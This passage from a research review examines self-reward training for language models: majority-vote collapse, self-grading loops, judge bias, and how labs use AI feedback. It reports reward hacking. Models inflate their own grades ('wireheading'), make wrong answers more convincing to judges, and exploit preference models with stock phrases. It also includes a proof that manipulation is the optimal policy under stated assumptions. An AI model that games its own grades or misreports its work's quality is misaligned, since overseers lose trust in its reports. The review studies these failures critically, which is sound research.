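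At each update, the program samples three answers and rewards those that match the majority. In the simplest policy gradient, without a baseline, three + answers push the logit up by 1 − p and three − answers push it down by p, before multiplying by the step size. Votes that split two to one cancel on average. The average push, or drift, is therefore

F = p³ · (1 − p) − (1 − p)³ · p = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

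The drift is positive when + leads and negative when − leads, so it always strengthens the current favourite. It is zero for an even split and shrinks toward zero as the model approaches certainty. With GRPO, only split votes contribute to the drift, but the formula is the same apart from a constant factor of √2.

#### The shared direction

Taken alone, each problem would settle on its own favourite answer, and nothing would drag them all towards the same one. But a network uses the same weights for every problem, and some changes to those weights move all the answers together. Examples are a bias towards one output token, a preference for certain numbers, or a habit of formatting. Ding represents this with a parameter v that all N problems share, alongside a separate parameter uᵢ for each:

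zᵢ = uᵢ + λ · v

The coupling λ sets how strongly the shared parameter affects each logit. Every update moves v, but it moves a given uᵢ only when that problem is in the batch. On average, the logits change at the rate

dzᵢ/dt = (η/N) · F(zᵢ) + η · λ² · ⟨F⟩

where η is the step size and ⟨F⟩ is the average drift over all the problems. The first term shrinks as the number of problems grows, and the second does not.

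Suppose half the problems start at a logit of 0.5 and the other half at −0.5. Their drifts cancel, so ⟨F⟩ is zero and v stays where it is. If chance then raises all the logits by 0.1, to 0.6 and −0.4, the drifts become +0.067 and −0.047, which average about +0.010. The shared parameter therefore moves further in the direction of the original shift, which makes the average drift larger still.

This feedback lasts only while the model is undecided on the problems, with p between about 0.21 and 0.79. Beyond that range, the drift gets weaker as confidence rises, so a shared shift shrinks instead. The outcome depends on whether the model becomes confident in its separate answers before the shared shift is large enough to overturn half of them. With more problems, each gets a smaller share of the updates and takes longer to settle, while the shared shift keeps growing at the same rate.

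#### The critical number of problems

By the time the problems leave the undecided range, the shared shift has grown by a factor of

( F_max / F_start )^(λ²N)

The largest possible drift, F_max, is 0.096 and occurs at the edge of that range. At a starting logit of 0.5 the drift is 0.058, so the ratio of the two is about 1.67. With a coupling of 0.1, the shift grows by this ratio raised to the power N/100, where N is the number of problems. That is a factor of about 1.2 with 32 problems, 1.9 with 128, and 14 with 512.

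Collapse occurs when this growth is enough to turn the initial random shift, of size δ, into one that flips answers. Setting the two equal gives the critical number of problems:

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / ( λ² · ln( F_max / F_start ) )

In Ding's simulations, collapse became likely once the growth factor reached about 14, so ln(1/δ) in the formula is effectively about 2.6. With that value, the threshold for the example above is roughly 510 problems, compared with 536 from a direct fit to the simulations. In the runs that collapsed, accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, which is no better than guessing, while the reward rose to 99.9%.

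The threshold is very sensitive to the coupling and the starting logit, and much less sensitive to batch size. Raising the coupling from 0.035 to 0.28 lowered the threshold from 5,750 problems to 60. Raising the starting logit from 0.15 to 1.1 increased it from 189 to 8,740. When every problem started outside the undecided range, no answers flipped in any run.

The theory explains why a threshold exists and why less certain models collapse sooner. But its close match with the 512 problems of He and colleagues doesn't support it, because the value 0.1 was chosen rather than measured. Ding also did not test a pretrained language model, which has many answers to choose from and many shared directions that change during training.

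### A test in small Transformers

Ding tested the mechanism in small Transformers, the type of network that language models use. The task was to determine whether the first three of six digits added up to more than the last three. Ding trained each network briefly on correct labels, then on the majority vote among its own answers. Ding ran this 924 times, varying the network design, starting confidence and number of problems.

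In the most informative comparison, Ding removed the shared direction, which moves all answers together. One design ran the network on the digits, ran it again with the two halves swapped, and subtracted the second result from the first, so any change that pushed all answers the same way cancelled out. This network never collapsed in 168 runs. When Ding added a strong shared bias back in, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. For this task, the shared direction therefore causes collapse.

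An ordinary network, without the subtraction, also became more likely to collapse as the number of training problems grew. With one starting network, none of the six runs on 16 problems collapsed, but all six collapsed on 512 or more.

Predicting collapse for a particular network was much harder. Ding measured the couplings before self-reward training and used them in a simulation of each case. In 71% of cases, the simulation correctly predicted whether most runs would collapse, but always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. The simulation was better at ranking cases by risk. One network's measurements implied almost no growth of a shared shift, yet it collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. In some networks the couplings changed quickly during training, so the initial measurements were soon out of date.

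### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to stop training before accuracy declines. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at about the same step on several test sets, so a small set of labelled problems can show when to stop. They used 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems. Stopping early preserves the initial gain but does not extend it, and choosing the stopping point this way requires some labelled answers.

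They also tried computing the starting model's majority answers once and using them as fixed labels. Training became much more stable, and accuracy was comparable to that of repeated voting. A stored answer is harder to exploit than the frozen certainty scorer that Zhao and colleagues tried, since the model must produce that particular answer. But some stored answers are wrong, and they are not corrected as the model improves.

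A third option was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, which Shafayat and colleagues identified without labels by the majority answer's share of the votes. This held off collapse for three passes, or about 1,100 updates, and performed comparably to training on the full set with an answer key. It also fits Ding's theory, in which a shared push has less effect on problems where the model starts out confident. All three tests used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model whose benchmark gains are the hardest to interpret.

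In the code experiments by Jin and colleagues, penalizing movement away from the starting model did little to prevent collapse. With self-certainty as the reward, the penalty slowed the decline, but by step 80 responses had still shrunk to about 1,460 tokens and accuracy had fallen to 13.0%. With average log-probability as the reward, the penalty raised final accuracy only from 13.9% to 14.2%.

Lin and colleagues based their remedy, TTRL-Guard, on the flip rate. It reduces the reward while a problem's majority answer keeps changing, gives a small reward to minority answers with at least a quarter of the votes, and skips some updates once a contested problem has settled. It raised average accuracy on four benchmarks above that of ordinary majority-vote training, from 24.1% to 29.2% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, from 42.3% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B.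 Llama still got worse on 28.0% of problems, down from 60.2% with ordinary training.

Lu and colleagues kept self-certainty but made it harder for a few very confident tokens to determine the reward. Their method, SIF, sorts the tokens of each response by self-certainty and averages self-certainty over ten windows of 100 tokens, from the most certain to the least. One response beats another if it scores higher in at least eight windows, and it earns a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the other responses in its group. The method ignores responses shorter than 550 tokens and groups in which every response earns the same reward.

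In their comparison of filtering methods, accuracy fell from a peak of 73.4% to 72.7% under SIF, and from 69.7% to 62.7% under plain self-certainty. Filtering out only short responses gave a final accuracy of 65.2%, and discarding responses at random gave 61.8%, so the comparisons between windows seem to matter. But the main runs lasted only 115 steps, which is long enough for plain self-certainty to fail in some runs but far short of the 1,000 steps at which the most stable run by He and colleagues collapsed.

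Other researchers combine several signals. PRISM adds a process reward model, a separate network that scores the steps of a solution, so part of its reward comes from outside the model being trained. *Two Is Better than One* (2026), by Joarder and colleagues, describes its combination of several internal rewards as free of collapse. Lu and colleagues included neither method in their comparison.

Ding's theory suggests adding a bonus for keeping the two answers equally common across problems. In all 24 runs with the small Transformer, a strong enough bonus stopped the network from giving the same answer to every problem. Accuracy still fell to the level of guessing, because the bonus blocked only the most obvious shared direction and the network learned another arbitrary rule that used both answers equally often.

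He et al. had more success by changing what the model scores. In the Countdown task, the model combines given numbers to reach a target, and checking an expression takes only simple arithmetic. They prompted the model to check its own solutions and used its judgments as the reward. The judgments became less accurate around step 200, as the model began to exploit them, but their accuracy then recovered while the true success rate kept rising. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B improved with only one of two checking prompts, whereas the instruction-tuned version improved with both.

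Self-reward could also serve as a brief first stage before training with outside rewards. Zhao and colleagues found that this helped on mathematics, but Jin and colleagues found no benefit for code. After 50 steps of self-certainty training, a model trained for 40 more steps with program tests scored 15.1%, about the same as the 15.4% from using program tests throughout. After 105 steps of self-certainty training, the same 40 steps with program tests brought the model to only 12.0%, so in this case a collapsed model was also harder to repair.

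## Experiments in which the model grades its own answers

When a model's reward comes from grading its own answers, researchers can test its judging skill directly and track it through training. They have to measure this skill separately from answer quality, because answers can improve while the judging stays the same, and the model can start giving higher grades to answers that are no better.

### Three rounds of self-rewarding

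The best-known experiment started from Llama 2 70B, Meta's base model. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers to instructions and 1,630 example evaluations to produce M1. M1 then answered new prompts, written by Llama 2-Chat, and graded its own answers out of five, which produced 3,964 preference pairs. Training M1 on those pairs with DPO produced M2, and training M2 on 6,942 pairs of its own produced M3. To decide when to stop training in each round, the researchers used Claude 2 to compare saved versions of the model.

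| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo (%) | 9.9 | 15.4 | 20.4 |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Mathematics, code and reasoning (out of 10) | 3.8 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Other subjects (out of 10) | 8.6 | 8.8 | 9.1 |
| Agreement with human rankings of pairs (%) | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |

GPT-4 decided the wins and gave the marks out of ten. It rated the later answers clearly higher, but they were also more than twice as long, and language-model judges tend to favour long answers. Human raters also preferred the later versions in a blind comparison on 50 prompts, but these raters were the researchers themselves. Mathematics hardly benefited, and accuracy on the GSM8K word problems fell slightly, from 60.3% to 57.7%. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has.

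The last row of the table shows how often the model's grades put a pair of responses in the same order as people's rankings. Training on human-checked evaluations raised this agreement from 65.1% to 78.7% before any self-reward. The two self-reward rounds added three percentage points, although their preference pairs contained no examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model that gets better at following instructions also gets better at following grading instructions.

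That explanation is plausible, but the gain is small. The test apparently covered about 500 pairs, so each percentage has a standard error of nearly two points. It is safer to conclude that the training changed the model's answers and left its judging skill intact.

### Grading the grades

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tried to train the model's judging, which *Self-Rewarding Language Models* had left untrained. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote seven answers to each prompt and eleven judgments of each answer. The same model then compared pairs of judgments of the answer whose scores varied most, and chose the more accurate judgment in each pair. The best and worst judgments became a DPO pair for training the model to judge, in addition to the usual pairs for training it to answer.

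Over four rounds, the model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. A control run without the judge training reached 35.5%. Both runs kept answers short by preferring the shortest of the high-scoring answers to each prompt.

The model's judging quickly became biased. It preferred the judgment with the higher score 63.0% of the time in the first round and 97.7% in the second. When two judgments gave the same score, its preference for whichever came first rose from 47.8% to 87.8%. The average grade it gave to a fixed model's answers rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. The researchers trained the judging only in the first two rounds, and they report that these biases prevented further improvement in the third.

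There is little evidence that the model became a better judge. On 170 pairs of answers for which GPT-4 had a consistent preference, the model agreed with GPT-4 56.0% of the time before training and 57.4% after four rounds, a difference well within the noise. In another test, each model picked its favourite and least favourite of seven answers, and GPT-4 compared the two. Agreement reached 64.5%, but it reached 64.4% in the control run, which had no judge training. Agreement with human rankings improved at first, but the gain did not last.

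When a model reviews its own judgments, there is no outside check, so a bias in the judgments can reappear in the review. Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026) list shared biases among the unsolved problems in their survey, *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*.

### Grading one step at a time

Long mathematical solutions are hard to grade as a whole. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o as a judge. Its agreement with people was 0.88 when it compared two candidate steps, but only 0.32 when it scored complete solutions. Choosing one of two options is easier than matching a score, which probably explains part of the difference.

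In one method, the model grades individual steps of its solution. It writes six candidates for the next step and compares them in pairs. The candidate with the most wins is added to the solution, and the best and worst candidates form a preference pair for DPO training.

When the models graded individual steps, their average scores on six mathematics benchmarks rose over three rounds, from 51.3% to 55.7% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 55.9% to 60.6% for the 72B version. When they graded whole answers, the 7B model's average rose from 51.9% to 53.1%, but the 72B model's fell from 57.1% to 55.8%. Small competition sets strongly affect these averages. Eight more correct answers on AIME and AMC account for 3.8 of the 4.7 points the 72B model gained from grading steps. Its score on the much broader MATH benchmark rose by only one point. The 7B model's gain on MATH, from 69.5% to 73.3%, is better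 evidence that grading steps helps.

Before the self-reward rounds, both models learned to judge steps from about 4,200 examples written by OpenAI's o1. The researchers kept only the judgments that matched a reward model trained on human-labelled steps. On 500 held-out comparisons, the 7B model then chose the better step 92.8% of the time and the 72B model 95.6%. After three rounds of self-reward, the figures were 92.2% and 95.6%. These results are flat, although Zhang and colleagues describe an upward trend in judging. As in the original loop, the models kept their ability to judge through training that used it constantly but never reinforced it.

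### Training only the judge

In *RECURSE*, Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained a model only to judge responses. The judge, Qwen3.5-9B in the main run, reads a response and a list of criteria, then writes its reasoning and a yes or no for each criterion. A copy with the same weights grades the reasoning from 0 to 4, and this grade is the only reward. Updates reinforce only the judge's text, but the copy receives the new weights after every step, so the grader changes too.

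In an alternative design, the copy that checked the model's judgments also answered yes or no, and training raised the reward without improving accuracy. Making "yes" more likely in the judgments also made it more likely in the checks, because the same weights produced both in the same format. Between steps 10 and 100, the reward rose from 0.47 to 0.70 while accuracy stayed at 73%. With the numerical grade, the reward rose from 0.48 to 0.66 and accuracy from 72% to 79%. The copy had the same evidence in both designs, so the format of its output alone caused the difference.

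The longer run shows both a real improvement and its limit:

| Test of the judge | Start | Best version (about step 130) | End (step 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult criteria (% correct) | 60.8 | 73.7 | 75.9 |
| All criteria (% correct) | 92.1 | 95.3 | 89.7 |
| Medical answers (% correct) | 82.5 | 85.9 | 82.9 |
| Summaries (correlation with human ratings) | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.35 |

Someone watching only the difficult criteria would have continued to the end and kept a judge that was worse than the original on two of the other tests. Liu and colleagues chose the stopping point using 100 prompts that people had checked. On those prompts they measured the judge's accuracy A and the average error e in the copy's grades, and combined them as

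V = ( A + 2(1 − e) ) / 3

The grader's error enters each update twice, because the update depends on the difference between two grades and each grade can be wrong. This way of deciding when to stop requires human labels, even though the reward does not.

Updating the grader during training seems to help. With a frozen copy of the starting model as grader, the judge reached only 62.7% on the difficult criteria. With a separate 27B model as grader, it reached 73.1%, nearly as high as with the synchronized copy, and did better on two of the three other tests reported. The experiment therefore favours an improving grader over a weak fixed one, but doesn't show that a model learns best from its own grading.

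This is the clearest case of self-reward improving a judging skill. *J-Zero* (2026), which trains a judge together with a solver and a writer of new tasks, reports a smaller gain. Its judge's accuracy on RM-Bench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 92.6% to 94.0%.

A better judge can also improve a model's answers by labeling data for further training. Liu and colleagues used their trained judge to label preference pairs for a 27B model, which then improved on three benchmarks by 0.6 to 2.4 points. With labels from the untrained judge, the changes ranged from −1.9 to +0.6 points. The judge affected the model's answers only through the training data, so the result is not evidence that the model evaluates its answers while writing them.

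### Wrong answers that convince the judge

Zhou used GSM8K questions to run a loop much like the one by Yuan and colleagues, so the model's grades could be checked against an answer key. Qwen3-4B had to answer with very little reasoning, which kept its accuracy near 20%. It wrote four answers to each question, accepted or rejected each one without seeing the key, and trained with DPO on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. Self-training raised the share of its answers that it accepted from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy went from 21% to 20%.

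To test whether the judge had become more lenient or the wrong answers more convincing, Zhou showed answers from before and after a round of training to a frozen copy of the original judge. It accepted 65% of the earlier wrong answers and 89% of the later ones, so the wrong answers had become more convincing to the judge. Models that had played no part in the training also accepted more of the later wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B's acceptance rate rose from 48% to 57%, and that of the larger Qwen3-14B rose from 57% to 77%. When Zhou rewarded matches with the answer key instead, the gap between acceptance and accuracy barely changed, and accuracy rose by three points.

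Zhou's figures imply that the judge accepted about 96% of correct answers both before and after training. But it lost the ability to reject wrong answers, and after training it accepted them at nearly the same rate as correct ones. The generation-verification gap, as Song and colleagues measure it, had therefore almost closed.

Qwen3-4B could have caught these errors with the same weights, since it got 93% of the problems right when it solved them itself as the judge. It still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers when the prompt told it to recompute the answer before judging, but only 1.2% when the prompt made it write down its own answer before comparing. A network can therefore have the knowledge needed to evaluate an answer without that knowledge affecting even its explicit verdict. This is a reason for caution about the harder question of whether such knowledge affects ordinary writing.

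Rewarding only answers that matched the judge's independent solution prevented the inflation. In three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. Accuracy stayed flat here too, so reliable grading was not enough to improve the model in two rounds.

Suppressing the model's reasoning made this a deliberately severe test. When Zhou let the model reason normally, it was right 84% of the time before training, and self-training produced a gap of only nine points between its acceptance rate and its accuracy. In a repeat with Gemma-3-12B, self-training inflated the acceptance rate in three of five runs and left it unchanged in the other two. *RLSR* (2025) reports successfully training a model on complex reasoning tasks with its own verdicts as the reward, and attributes the success to the fact that checking an answer is easier than finding one. It lists as an open problem how to prevent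 reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better.

### When the grade itself is the reward

None of these loops directly rewards a model for giving itself a high grade. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested what happens when training does. "Wireheading" means manipulating the measurement that produces a reward instead of doing the task. The term comes from experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through implanted electrodes.

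The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, each trained under three conditions. In the control condition, the model only answered, and an outside score was the reward. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its answer, but the reward was still the outside score. In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's grade was the reward. The tasks were classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing news articles in one sentence. Each run used REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, for 500 rounds over 100 examples.

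On summaries, Llama's reward in the selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while its actual score stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control run. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. On summaries, grade inflation was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and about 0.55 when training ignored the grade. On film reviews, it was about 0.20 when the grade was the reward. When training ignored the grade, it was close to zero or negative on film reviews and arithmetic.

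The 0.55 is hard to interpret because the "accuracy" of a summary was its ROUGE score, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. A good summary in different words can score low, so a model that gives it 0.75 is not necessarily overconfident. The difference of 0.37 between the two conditions is better evidence, because the model wrote a grade in both and only the source of the reward changed.

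#### The dominance lemma

Africa and Ting also prove that manipulation is the best policy under certain assumptions. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are discounted by a factor γ < 1 per step. The proof assumes that in every state some manipulating action has an expected reward of 1, and that actions aimed at the task earn at most r_task < 1 on average.

Manipulating at every step then earns

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

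which is the largest total possible. Starting with a task action and behaving optimally afterwards earns at most r_task + γ/(1 − γ). Manipulating is therefore better by at least 1 − r_task. If honest work earns at most 0.8, every honest step costs at least 0.2.

In the selfgrade condition, the model's action is to write an answer y and a grade g for that answer, and its reward is g. The model manipulates its reward when it writes g = 1.

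The lemma depends heavily on its assumptions. If the model could do the task perfectly, honest grades would also earn 1 and manipulation would have no advantage. The lemma also shows which policy is best, but not that training will find it. That policy need not give bad answers, because a correct answer with a grade of 1 earns as much as nonsense with a grade of 1. Mistral-7B kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat the task and the grade as separate sources of reward. But a correct answer adds nothing to the reward in this condition, so the model may have stayed accurate only because the reward did not penalize correct answers.

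#### Two routes to a higher grade

The contrast with the loop by Yuan and colleagues is visible in the policy gradient. Africa and Ting update the probabilities of both the answer and the grade, so with baseline b the average update is

E[ (g − b) · ∇ log π(y | x) ] + E[ (g − b) · ∇ log π(g | x, y) ]

The left-hand term makes an answer more likely if it tends to get high grades, while the right-hand term makes high grades more likely regardless of the answer. DPO on pairs of answers has a counterpart only to the left-hand term, because it uses the grade to label the pair and never reinforces the grade itself. In the honest condition, the reward depends only on the answer, so the right-hand term averages to zero.

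Raising the grade directly is much easier than learning to write better summaries. Once every grade is close to 1, g − b is close to zero in both terms, so training also stops improving the answers. In this design, reinforcement makes the written grade nearly constant, whatever the quality of the answer. The models might still have some internal estimate of quality, but Africa and Ting measured only what the models wrote.

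Removing the direct route stops training from directly pushing the judge's output to become useless, which helps explain why models kept their judging skill in the loops that only label pairs. The grades are still not safe, since Zhou's model raised its grades through its answers alone.

### Judges and their own text

A judge might also favour a response because the judge wrote it. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that three models could tell their own text from text by humans and other models more often than chance. Fine-tuning could make this recognition stronger or weaker, and the models' preference for their own text changed roughly in proportion. This suggests that recognition helps cause the preference.

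Measuring a model's bias toward its own answers is difficult because a strong model's answers may deserve higher grades. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own responses with separate reference judgments of their quality. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of equal quality. Eight models favoured their own text, nine favoured the other text, and three were close to neutral. On a scale where zero means no bias, scores ranged from +0.31 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

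In self-reward, a model's fixed bonus for its own text cancels out, because all the responses in a group come from that model. A preference for its most typical responses would not cancel out, and would make self-judgment behave somewhat like a certainty reward. The errors in Zhou's experiment were largely due to a different problem, blind spots that many models share, since judges from other model families accepted the same errors.

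### Puzzles that are easy to check

Self-judgment has worked better on tasks where checking an answer is a short, separate calculation. In the Countdown experiment, He and colleagues trained the 1.7B and 4B base versions of Qwen3 on 4,000 puzzles. They compared rewards based on the model's own yes-or-no checks with rewards based on average log-probability and on a program that correctly verified each solution. For both models, the self-checks led to higher accuracy on 1,000 new puzzles than the log-probability reward, and accuracy kept improving without the collapse typical of confidence rewards. The instruction-tuned 1.7B model started above 60% accuracy and finished above 80%.

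He and colleagues classify self-checking as an external reward because it relies on arithmetic, which stays valid as the model changes. But the reward was computed without a calculator, so the model still had to do the arithmetic correctly.

They interpret the recovery in reward accuracy after step 200 as a sign that the model resisted exploiting its own checks. But a checker that accepted every solution would have a reward accuracy equal to the success rate, so its accuracy would also rise as the solutions improved. The continued rise in the true success rate is stronger evidence that the checks still helped distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones.

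Countdown differs from GSM8K in what a check involves. To check a Countdown solution, the model evaluates the given expression and compares the result with the target, whereas to check a bare answer to a word problem, it has to solve the problem again. Zhou's judge usually failed to do so unless the prompt forced it to commit to an answer.

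## Self-judgment in the training of released models

Anthropic began using AI judgments to help train its Claude models in 2023, according to *Claude's new constitution*. The Chinese companies Moonshot AI and DeepSeek have since published their own methods. Their reports give more detail about how the training worked than about how much each part contributed. In each case, it matters whether the judge has the same weights as the model being trained, and what evidence from outside the model could show that a judgment is wrong.

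### Judging against written principles

Anthropic's original method, described in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), has two stages. In the first, the researchers took a model trained with human feedback only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The model answered, criticised its answer using a written principle, and rewrote it. It repeated the criticism and rewriting several times, with principles drawn at random from a list of 16. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.

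In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt, and a feedback model chooses the less harmful one according to a principle. The label is the probability the feedback model gives to each choice, so a 70% preference counts as 0.7 rather than 1. A preference model then learns from 182,831 of these labels and from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. Its scores are the reward for reinforcement learning.

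The network being trained does not grade its own current answers in either stage. The helpful model writes the criticisms, but a different network learns from the revisions. The feedback model is usually another pretrained model, and its judgments reach the policy only through the preference model. When training went on too long, the policy exploited the preference model by becoming overly harsh or by adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to hostile prompts.

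In one variant, the feedback model reasoned in writing before it chose. Its probabilities were then close to 0% or 100%, and policies trained on them gave more extreme answers. Bai and colleagues got better results by limiting every probability to between 40% and 60%, which preserves the feedback model's preference but discards nearly all of its confidence.

They also tested whether the written criticism was necessary by having models revise their answers without it. Large models' revisions were almost equally harmless with or without the criticism. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or overstated criticisms, but its revisions were generally better than the original answers. A model can therefore criticize its answer and then improve it without the criticism causing the improvement.

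Character training, a variant that Anthropic introduced with Claude 3, comes closer to self-judgment. According to Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024), researchers write a list of traits, such as telling people the truth and not just what they want to hear. Claude writes messages relevant to a trait. It is then shown the traits, writes several answers to each message, and ranks its answers by how well they fit the traits. A preference model learns from the rankings. No person rates the answers, but researchers closely check how each trait changes the model's behaviour. Anthropic does not specify whether the version of Claude that ranks the answers is the one being trained.

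Humans no longer write the standard alone either. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors. Claude also uses the document to create many kinds of training data, according to *Claude's new constitution*.

### A critic updated on checkable tasks

Moonshot trained Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, with verifiable rewards for mathematics, logic and programming. For creative writing and other open-ended tasks, Moonshot used what *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) calls a self-critique rubric reward. It first taught K2 to judge answers using public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, K2 wrote several answers to a prompt and then, acting as critic, ranked them by comparing them in pairs.

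The critic judges responses against written rubrics. Some are general, covering clarity, conversational fluency and an objective tone, and Moonshot's staff wrote others for particular kinds of instruction. Further rules are meant to prevent reward hacking. They forbid opening with praise for the user or the question, and they forbid explaining why the answer is good, since that would be an easy way to sway the critic.

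Moonshot keeps updating the critic during training with K2's attempts at the checkable tasks, where the correct verdict is known. This is meant to improve the critic's judgment on open-ended tasks too, so that learning to recognise a failed program also makes it better at judging a short story. That may happen, but *Kimi K2 Technical Report* gives no measurement of the critic's accuracy on open-ended tasks. It also does not make clear whether the critic and the policy share one set of weights throughout training.

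Moonshot acknowledges that K2 may overstate its certainty because the rubrics penalize hedges such as "I might be wrong" and favour a single decisive answer. Certainty rewards also made words such as "maybe" rarer.

For the next version, Moonshot extended this kind of judging to coding agents, search agents and other tasks, using the judges' scores to supplement verified rewards. *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes using several alternative rubrics so that the model being trained does not overfit to one. It calls the judges generative reward models, meaning language models that evaluate responses, but does not state that they are the same model as the one being trained.

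### Rewarding an accurate grade

Mathematical proofs written in ordinary prose have no final answer to compare with a reference, and proof-checking software cannot process them. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to write such proofs. When the model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to rate the proof correct even when a separate verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore rewarded the model for assessing its proofs accurately.

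The researchers first trained a verifier, a language model that lists a proof's problems and predicts its score. It learned from proofs that mathematical experts had scored as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound apart from minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier could earn full reward by predicting the correct score, even if it invented the problems, so the researchers trained a meta-verifier, also on expert ratings, to check whether the listed problems were real. Adding this check to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of its analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same.

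The proof-writing model, called the generator, then writes a proof and an assessment that ends in a score s′. The verifier gives the proof a score s, and the assessment receives a quality rating m between 0 and 1. For a response in the right format, the reward is

R = 0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's score for its own proof | Highest possible reward |
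|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the reward were simply s′, as in the wireheading experiment by Africa and Ting, the generator would do best by giving itself a 1 every time. Under the actual reward, claiming a 1 for a worthless proof earns nothing. The weights also keep the generator from writing bad proofs just because they are easy to assess, since raising the proof's score by one level adds 0.38, more than the 0.24 available for the assessment.

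That 0.24 can still have a large effect. If every proof in a group fails, only the self-assessments distinguish the responses. Suppose one of four responses correctly gives itself a 0, with a sound analysis, and the other three claim a 1. The rewards are 0.24, 0, 0 and 0, which GRPO's standard normalization turns into +1.73 for the first and −0.58 for the others. One correct answer to 17 × 24 among three wrong ones gives the same values. On problems the generator cannot solve, training therefore encourages it to admit failure as strongly as it encourages a correct answer elsewhere.

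A grade that is accurate in this sense may not reflect the actual uncertainty. Suppose a proof has a 60% chance of getting a 1 from the verifier and a 40% chance of getting a 0. Leaving m aside, the expected value of 1 − |s′ − s| is 0.6 if the generator claims a 1, 0.5 if it claims 0.5, and 0.4 if it claims a 0. The generator therefore does best by claiming a perfect proof. With squared error instead, claiming 0.5 would be the best of the three, with an expected value of 0.75.

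#### Who checks the verifier

The generator and the verifier have separate weights during training, but in each round the generator starts as a copy of the verifier. From the second round on, the verifier starts from a model that can both generate and verify. The two could easily miss the same errors, which makes the experts' labels important.

In the last two rounds, however, an automated procedure replaced the experts. The verifier analysed each new proof many times, and a low score counted only if enough of the analyses behind it passed meta-verification. If no analysis found a genuine problem, the procedure labelled the proof 1, the top score. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgment. Even so, if every analysis missed a mistake, the flawed proof would have entered the training data labelled as perfect.

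Experts did grade the final results. Using a large amount of computation on each problem, the model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates.

In another test, the generator revised each proof up to seven times, stopping early if it gave the proof full marks. Each prompt included its previous proof and assessment. Average quality rose with the number of revisions, and the proofs the generator rated highest among 32 attempts were clearly better than average. The final verifier scored the proofs, so the test would not reveal any errors that both it and the generator tend to miss.

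If the assessments caused the improvement, the model's self-evaluation influenced what it wrote, though through text in the prompt. But Shao and colleagues do not report a run with revisions and no assessments, and the large models tested by Bai and colleagues revised about as well without criticism. The experiment also cannot show whether anything inside the network evaluates the first proof while the model is writing it.

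#### One network for both roles

For DeepSeek's general-purpose model, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using the policy itself as the judge on tasks that are hard to verify, with reinforcement learning improving its judging and its answers together. The training data includes rubrics and a small, varied set of human annotations. A judgment presumably earns reward by matching the annotations, but the description does not specify this.

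DeepSeek uses this reinforcement learning to train specialist models for different subjects. The final model then writes text and learns to match the token probabilities of more than ten specialists on that text. Self-judgment therefore affects the released model indirectly, through imitation of the specialists.

### What could show the judge to be wrong

| Method | Judge | Same weights as the model in training? | Standard | Connection to something outside |
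|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | Feedback model | No | 16 principles | Human-written principles, human labels for helpfulness |
| Character training | Claude | Not specified | List of traits | Human-written traits, researchers' checks |
| Kimi K2 | K2 as critic | Unclear | Several sets of rubrics | Checkable tasks, preference data |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Verifier, which also checks the generator's self-assessment | No | Rubric for proofs | Expert-scored proofs and analyses |
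| DeepSeek-V4 | The policy | Yes | Rubrics | Small set of human annotations |

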